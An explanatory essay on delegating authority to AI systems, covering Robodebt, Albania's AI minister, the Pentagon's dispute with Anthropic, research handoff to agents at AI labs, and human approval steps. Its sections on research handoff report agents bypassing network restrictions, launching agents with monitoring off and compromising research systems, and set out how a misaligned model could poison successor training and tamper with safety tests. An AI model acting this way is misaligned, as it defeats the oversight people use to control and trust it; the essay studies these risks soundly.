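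The government had early warnings from the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, whose members ruled against debts based on averages from 2017. The department didn't appeal, so the question didn't reach a court. Other people with similar debts couldn't rely on the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them. Victoria Legal Aid then helped two women bring cases in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and days later the court declared that the debt of one of the women, Deanna Amato, was unlawful.

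The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this and had to repay it. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

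Robodebt shows that a system with little capability can do great harm when an institution acts on its output. It also complicates the idea of delegation, because ministers and officials deliberately gave the software a power they didn't have themselves. Nobody in the department had the right to claim a debt based on an average. The delegation was therefore invalid from the beginning, and it took more than four years to withdraw.

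### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Diella had started in January as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and documents. Rama promised that decisions on public tenders would pass to it step by step and that the tenders would then be free of corruption. A week later an animated woman in traditional dress addressed parliament as Diella, and opposition members protested.

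The presidential decree behind the announcement only made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and overseeing its work. It did not give the software the power to award contracts. Under Albania's procurement law at the time, that power belonged to the ministries and agencies making the purchases, and their officials were accountable for how they used it.

Showing that Diella has held a decision right since then would require an example of a tender in which its choice bound those officials, not just its title. If Albania did give it that right, much of the real authority would go to the people who set the criteria for each tender and maintain the software. A bidder who had once bribed the official in charge of a contract might try to bribe those people instead.

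### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Unlike Albania, the Pentagon was already using an AI system for serious work and wanted fewer limits on it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

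Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In the winter of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

It argued that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that AI could threaten Americans' privacy if the government used it for large-scale surveillance. A developer has some claim to be heard on reliability, because it has tested its model more thoroughly than any customer has.

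Pentagon officials argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions its software will carry out. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes their practical worry that Claude might fail a commander when he needed it. According to the court record, Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work, but kept both exclusions.

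Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic also forbids uses in battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the restrictions would interfere with ordinary defence work. The court case centred on the two narrower exclusions.

The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the country fights, since its leaders answer to elected politicians and Anthropic's don't. That doesn't oblige a company to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. Accepting the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would have left Anthropic dependent on laws that barely cover autonomous weapons. Permission also wouldn't have committed the Pentagon to using such weapons, and it could still have kept a person in charge of every strike.

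The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and went further than taking its business elsewhere. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

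The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| Law | Whose conduct counts as a risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10 | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, set the designation aside on 27 August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Any person who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it | The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

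Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and that a company that openly enforces its contract isn't an adversary as the law uses the term. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it.

The appeals court based its decision on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"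 (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's concern has some basis in how these models work. If Claude's limits existed only in a contract, a commander could break the contract in an emergency and deal with the legal dispute later. He can't override a refusal that comes from training. Park identified the same problem for businesses, which can configure a model but cannot undo its developer's training.

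But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could apply to any of them. The department would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Anthropic argues that these conditions offer little protection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's request for a rehearing, in which Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors and complains that Hegseth gave it no notice or chance to respond.

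Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request on 20 October. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he issued the formal findings, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also feared developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban.

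The appeals court's ruling remains in force while all its judges consider whether to rehear the case. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

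The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from other parts of the federal government, and the Pentagon has found it hard to do without the company. CNBC reported that US forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael himself called the company's Mythos model a national security matter because it can find and repair software vulnerabilities. On 20 November, he said the department no longer used Claude for war activities or for anything else that Anthropic refuses to allow. Hegseth had the authority from the start to revoke Claude's access, but his department expected that to take six months.

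### Explicit grants and defaults

A grant is explicit when someone with authority over a decision chose to hand it over and knew roughly what that included. Several of these cases meet this definition only in part.

| Who made the grant | Explicit | By default |
|---|---|---|
| Comet users | The errand | The method, and the absence of approval steps |
| Claude Code users | Full auto-approval, for those who switched it on | Auto mode, for those who have kept the setting since August 2026 |
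| Walmart | Bargaining over chosen terms with chosen suppliers | Little |
| Australia's cabinet and Department of Human Services | Automated debt recovery | A debt based on averages when the recipient didn't reply |
| Albania's government | A title and a promise about tenders | Nothing established |
| The Pentagon | Use of Claude on classified networks, with two exclusions | Claude's refusals of tasks, which came from Anthropic's training |

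Walmart's grant of authority is the clearest, because Walmart set out in advance what the software could offer. Authority is least clearly granted in the consumer products, where users choose a goal and the company that made the agent decides most of what follows, including how often the agent stops to ask the user.

Defaults matter most when the people they affect are unlikely to change them. Australia's benefit recipients could correct the department's figures, but only if they received the letter, understood it and still had their payslips. Claude Code's users are in a much better position, since many write software for a living and can change a setting in seconds. When Anthropic introduced the new default, it left auto mode off for large business customers, so someone at each company has to decide to turn it on.

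## How much of their own research have AI companies handed to AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI also use their agents to build the next generation of models, often using versions not yet released to customers. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected this figure and many others from the companies' own publications in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the software that monitors them. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents inside the company. This includes doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to research and which steps to approve. Handoff would be complete if agents developed their own successors and no person directed, carried out, reviewed or authorised any of the work.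 So far the companies have delegated most of the work and much of the reviewing, but few of the important decisions.

### Doing the work

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In June the figure was 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A program that Claude writes counts as entirely Claude's in these figures, even if an engineer decided exactly what it should do.

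Anthropic has also rated how independently Claude works, using six automation levels that Epoch AI researchers proposed in June. The table uses the results that Pistillo and colleagues cite for August. The shares for the lower levels follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
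| AL0 to AL2 | People work without AI at AL0 and with increasing help above it | Under 10% |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large chunks under close direction; people make the decisions and put the pieces together | More than 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of a task from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| AL5 | Agents work with full autonomy | None that Anthropic measured |

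The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent six months later. But "led" has a narrower meaning here than usual. A researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, and Claude might read the logs, test several explanations and write a fix. Claude has led that task, even though the researcher chose it and approved the fix.

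The company-wide average could also hide large differences between lines of research. Claude might lead every task in one line and very few in the others, in which case agents could already be improving models in that one line with little human involvement.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, as of mid-August. Until June, the agents' total had been below the human one. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including those that other agents start, and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* works out that the ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The measure counts all running time equally, whether or not the agent solves the problem.

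The latest figure is 5.7, but it may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Pistillo and colleagues treat it, like the earlier figures, as a ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it as agent-workdays per researcher per *calendar* day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the ratio to human workdays would be about 8.

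The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. The rate was 29 per cent for building the environments in which models train, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models.

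Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give an agent. Agents also still need help, and in the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

### Reviewing the work

By June, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. The company later found that Claude's sessions spent around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to hand the checking to AI as well.

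Most of the published figures concern checks for harmful behaviour rather than for quality. Anthropic's monitoring software scans transcripts of what its agents wrote and did, and flags about 100,000 a week as possibly harmful. That is one or two in every thousand, so the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. More software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts overall. Pistillo and colleagues derived this rate from Anthropic's figures, which cover only its most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review.

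These rates count only dedicated safety review, and the engineer who asked for a piece of code may well read it too. A low rate could be harmless if the software reliably picked out the worst cases. Suppose ten of the week's 100,000 flags concerned real sabotage. Reviewers who chose 50 at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing any of the ten, but they would see all of them if the software put those cases at the top of the list. The software therefore has a good deal of real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over what the company treats as a problem.

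Outsiders can't tell how good that selection is. Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting faults in records of real agent activity, but no company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps. The automated monitors can also share blind spots with the models they check, and OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

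Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, companies take time to act on it. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Anthropic almost always reviews flags within a week, but an agent can do much more in that time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers who together read 50 a week would need nearly two years to get through them, although a company would presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

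### Choosing the direction and giving approval

People still make the decisions with the largest consequences. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. At both companies, senior decision-makers such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees approve the steps that would be hardest to reverse.

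Pistillo and colleagues accept this in the body of their report and call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff. In their summary, however, they infer from the 26 per cent figure that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. The definition of "AI leads" doesn't support that, because people approve the results at that level, and an agent can lead thousands of coding tasks without deciding whether to release anything.

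There is better evidence that agents have begun to influence the direction of research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the overall direction. OpenAI researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, said all the central ideas in that work came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring said all the main ideas in both models still came from people. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

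People have also kept the power to stop the work, and OpenAI used it this summer. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service its agents trained on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of possible critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. The managers' decision about Astra held, but it hardly reduced total training.

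The companies have promised less about who will decide in future. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. Its list of decisions that people make describes the situation in September and does not commit the company to leaving those decisions with people. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to have companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people.

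They also expect complete handoff soon, because companies forecast that AI will develop its own successors in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's published goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which would not be complete handoff as they define it. The Decoder describes a similar scenario from Anthropic, in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is heading toward this scenario. Whether it continues to do so depends on what its managers approve once agents can make good proposals of their own.

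### How a misaligned system could shape its successor

A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system could do lasting damage in AI research because it would be helping to make the next system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage experiments on alignment or poison the training of later models. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could become a cycle:

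1. A company assigns research to a model that it wrongly believes to be aligned.
2. The model influences its successor's training. It might corrupt the training data or the software that scores answers, or hold back research that would have exposed the problem.
3. It also interferes with the successor's safety tests, so that the successor appears safe.
4. The company puts the successor to work on the next model. The successor has the same fault and more ability to hide it.

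The first step is the easiest to believe. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from models in ordinary use. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, examined the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Agents also have the kind of access the next two steps require, because they filter training data, supply some of the scores that models learn from, and help build and analyse safety tests.

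It is much less clear that a model would try to pass on its goals. The model would have to care about its successor's goals, and act on this over many separate sessions without other agents or people noticing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on an evaluation, which doesn't require caring about later models.

But a successor could acquire a fault without any such plan. If a model that takes shortcuts also scores the next model's answers in training, it may reward shortcuts and so teach the next model to take them. This seems more likely in the near term, because it requires only carelessness and a fault that developers have already seen. People can break the cycle by refusing to approve a new model, but they first need to know that something is wrong, and for that they rely partly on tests that agents helped to run.

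### How reliable are the figures?

Nearly all these numbers come from companies with an interest in how their progress looks. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Such a classifier could miss some failures, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

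Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risk from automated research. METR's earlier work had shown that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic employees have since reported that the company's best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system.

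METR's report of 5 November is the best outside check so far. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff. They found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it on a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

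If employees say AI makes them 12 times as productive but their company progresses no more than twice as fast, they may be overestimating, or the work AI speeds up may not be what limits progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, favors the second explanation, using reasoning similar to Amdahl's law. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and less from AI working fully autonomously. This fits the automation ratings, in which most of the work is collaborative. METR sees signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more, and it found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

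Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments but uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

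Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere ran a smaller experiment that did not depend on a developer's internal data. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

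Agents do far better when the answer already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they went from reproducing about 20 per cent of published results on one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them 15 months later. The Princeton experiment covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written the results, and newer models may do better. But its agents failed mainly at judging which ideas deserved more work, and OpenAI's researchers think they are still better at this than their own agents.

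## Does a human approval step keep the decision in human hands?

At the AI companies, people still approve the most consequential steps, although agents prepare much of what those people see. Similarly, in many other organisations a system recommends a decision and a person signs it. That person keeps formal authority, but whether she has real authority depends on what she knows, how much time she has and what happens if she says no.

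### A recruiter and a shortlist

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the system sends the recruiter ten names, and she picks five of them to interview.

The system has already selected the recruiter's evidence by condensing each CV into a short summary. If the summary mentions a two-year gap in someone's employment but omits the parent's illness that explains it, the recruiter sees only the gap, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Park draws on economic research showing that whoever controls the information a decision-maker receives can limit the conclusions she can reach.

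The system has also ranked the 400 applicants. The recruiter may be free to read every application, but at six minutes each that would take her 40 hours, while reading the top ten takes one. If she reads only those ten and the system ranked the best applicant 60th, she will miss him however carefully she reads.

Five of the ten names are also ticked by default, and she can accept them with one click. To replace one, she has to untick it, choose someone else and type a reason. Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial when managers must defend every departure from a recommendation.

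Finally, the system works faster than she does. Because it saves time, her employer gives her 30 vacancies a week. Reading the shortlists alone properly would now take her 30 hours a week, not counting time spent talking to candidates, so she starts to skim.

An auditor might check whether she is still in charge by counting how often she overrules the system. Replacing two of the five ticked names would give her a healthy-looking override rate of 40 per cent, but that rate leaves out the 390 people she never considered. Much of the authority over those 390 people belongs to whoever chose the system's criteria, perhaps a colleague in another department or an engineer at the vendor.

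### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. In a simulated emergency, students followed a robot away from the fire exits. A related problem is anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that people agree with a system's decision more often when they see it before making their own. The recruiter sees boxes that are already ticked, so she starts from the system's answer every time.

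In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot that is often wrong. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting one to others.

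People who worked alone got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71 per cent right when its answer was correct and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the people who worked alone.

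Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, when a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning it through. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one part of the work while the person still controls the reasoning.

The 80 per cent figure covers only questions where people chose to ask for help, and they may have asked more often when they were stuck. Some of their trust was reasonable. Someone who has found chatbots reliable has little reason to suspect that researchers have rigged this one, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. GPT-4o is no longer current, but that matters less here than in most experiments because the researchers decided which answers would be wrong.

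A broader test is whether people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the recruiter does. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a similar analysis of generative AI that updates automatically as new papers appear. The table gives their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

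| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly older AI | 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| Person with AI, compared with a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people do better, but an organisation would have got better results on these tasks by using only the stronger of the two. In the 2024 analysis, the loss was clearest for tasks where people chose between set options (−0.27), as an approver does. For tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, though the gain could have been due to chance.

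Two tasks from one set of experiments show how the loss arises. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When they identified birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

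The participants who judged the hotel reviews did more than rubber-stamp the AI's predictions. They overruled some of them, and scored four percentage points lower than the 73 per cent they would have got by accepting every one. An approver can therefore have real influence over a decision and still make it worse. An organisation that cared only about accuracy might take this as a reason to remove the approver. But hiring decisions can't be checked against known correct answers, and the recruiter may be there partly to ask whether the system is looking for the right kind of person.

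The 2026 figures need more caution than the earlier ones. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the −0.35 figure is based on far fewer results than the +0.53 figure. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced.

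### What reliance does to the reviewer

A reviewer who can spot mistakes today may lose that ability if she stops doing the work herself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas on the screen. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

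The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave similar reasons for doubting that AI alone caused the drop. Results from Okumura and colleagues suggest learning rather than skill loss, according to the journal commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The software in Poland was also an image-recognition system, not a language model. The finding is therefore a reason to look for skill loss among people who supervise today's AI agents, but it can't show how common that loss is.

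Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that a person loses power in a situation when her beliefs become inaccurate, her value judgements stop being her own, or her actions no longer fit her values. A person can therefore lose a skill without losing control. They point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less able to go where she wants.

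They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60 per cent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than GPT-4o but no longer Anthropic's newest model. In some conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its text word for word, and came back for the next message. The users approved every message, since only they could send it. Some later regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

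Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. These figures mostly measure the *potential* for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in about one conversation in 5,600. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking advice may not return to say so. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

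Claude rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. Users' own feedback may matter more for approval steps. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that she kept control.

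Mitchell and colleagues build on this finding to argue that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue her own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results. She tires and begins to approve by habit, and over months she does less of the underlying work and understands it less well. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more of the work.

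Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next model on it, so the model gets better at producing plans that tired people approve. Some evidence supports individual steps, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and offer no experiment of their own.

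One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often partway through a multi-step plan. That difference is real, but people do seem to adapt in part. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt from the agent but rejected its plans much more often. They may have saved their attention for the more important choices, although the agent may not follow even a sound plan.

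### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise bad systems. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these rules require, so the rules don't fix a faulty algorithm. But they make it easier to adopt, because an agency can answer doubts about accuracy or fairness by pointing to the official who reviews each case, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm.

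It doesn't follow that an agency should remove the reviewer. Robodebt became more dangerous when Australia stopped having staff do the checking and left recipients to find the errors. Green's argument is strongest when an agency adds a reviewer to make a doubtful system acceptable, without asking whether she could stop it from doing harm.

The reviewer may also take the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human in an automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Suppose the shortlisting system rejects older applicants, and one of them complains. The company can produce the recruiter's approval, but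 the people who chose the criteria signed nothing. The recruiter had 30 shortlists to review that week and never saw his application.

A reviewer who could be blamed might be more careful, which is part of the case for having a named person sign. But care helps only if she can tell when the system is wrong. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight usually focus on the professional who operates the system and neglect the person whose life it affects. Even complete control over the shortlist by a recruiter doesn't give a rejected applicant a chance to question it.

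### When review works

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is good evidence that how often people reject a chatbot's wrong answers depends on the conditions they work under. They offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people without the money or the feedback. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't merely become more suspicious of the chatbot.

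Even so, they followed the wrong advice more often than not. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which makes the result hard to apply to hiring. A company can easily reward a recruiter for good choices, but it would struggle to tell her which choices were good. She learns how the people she hired turned out, but almost never how the people she rejected would have done.

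The effect of *time* is uncertain. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 47 to 33 per cent, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. When they pooled all three experiments, time pressure did increase surrender, though the estimate was imprecise. More time probably helps, but a reviewer can't do much with an extra hour if they can see only the system's own summary.

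She therefore needs independent information. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record of where the two differ. The recruiter could also read a random sample of the rejected applications. Suppose the system has wrongly rejected 39 of the 390. If she reads 20 applications, which takes two hours, she has almost a nine in ten chance of coming across at least one wrongly rejected candidate. If the system has wrongly rejected only four, her chance falls to about one in five. Sampling can reveal widespread errors, but it will often miss a fault that affects only a few people.

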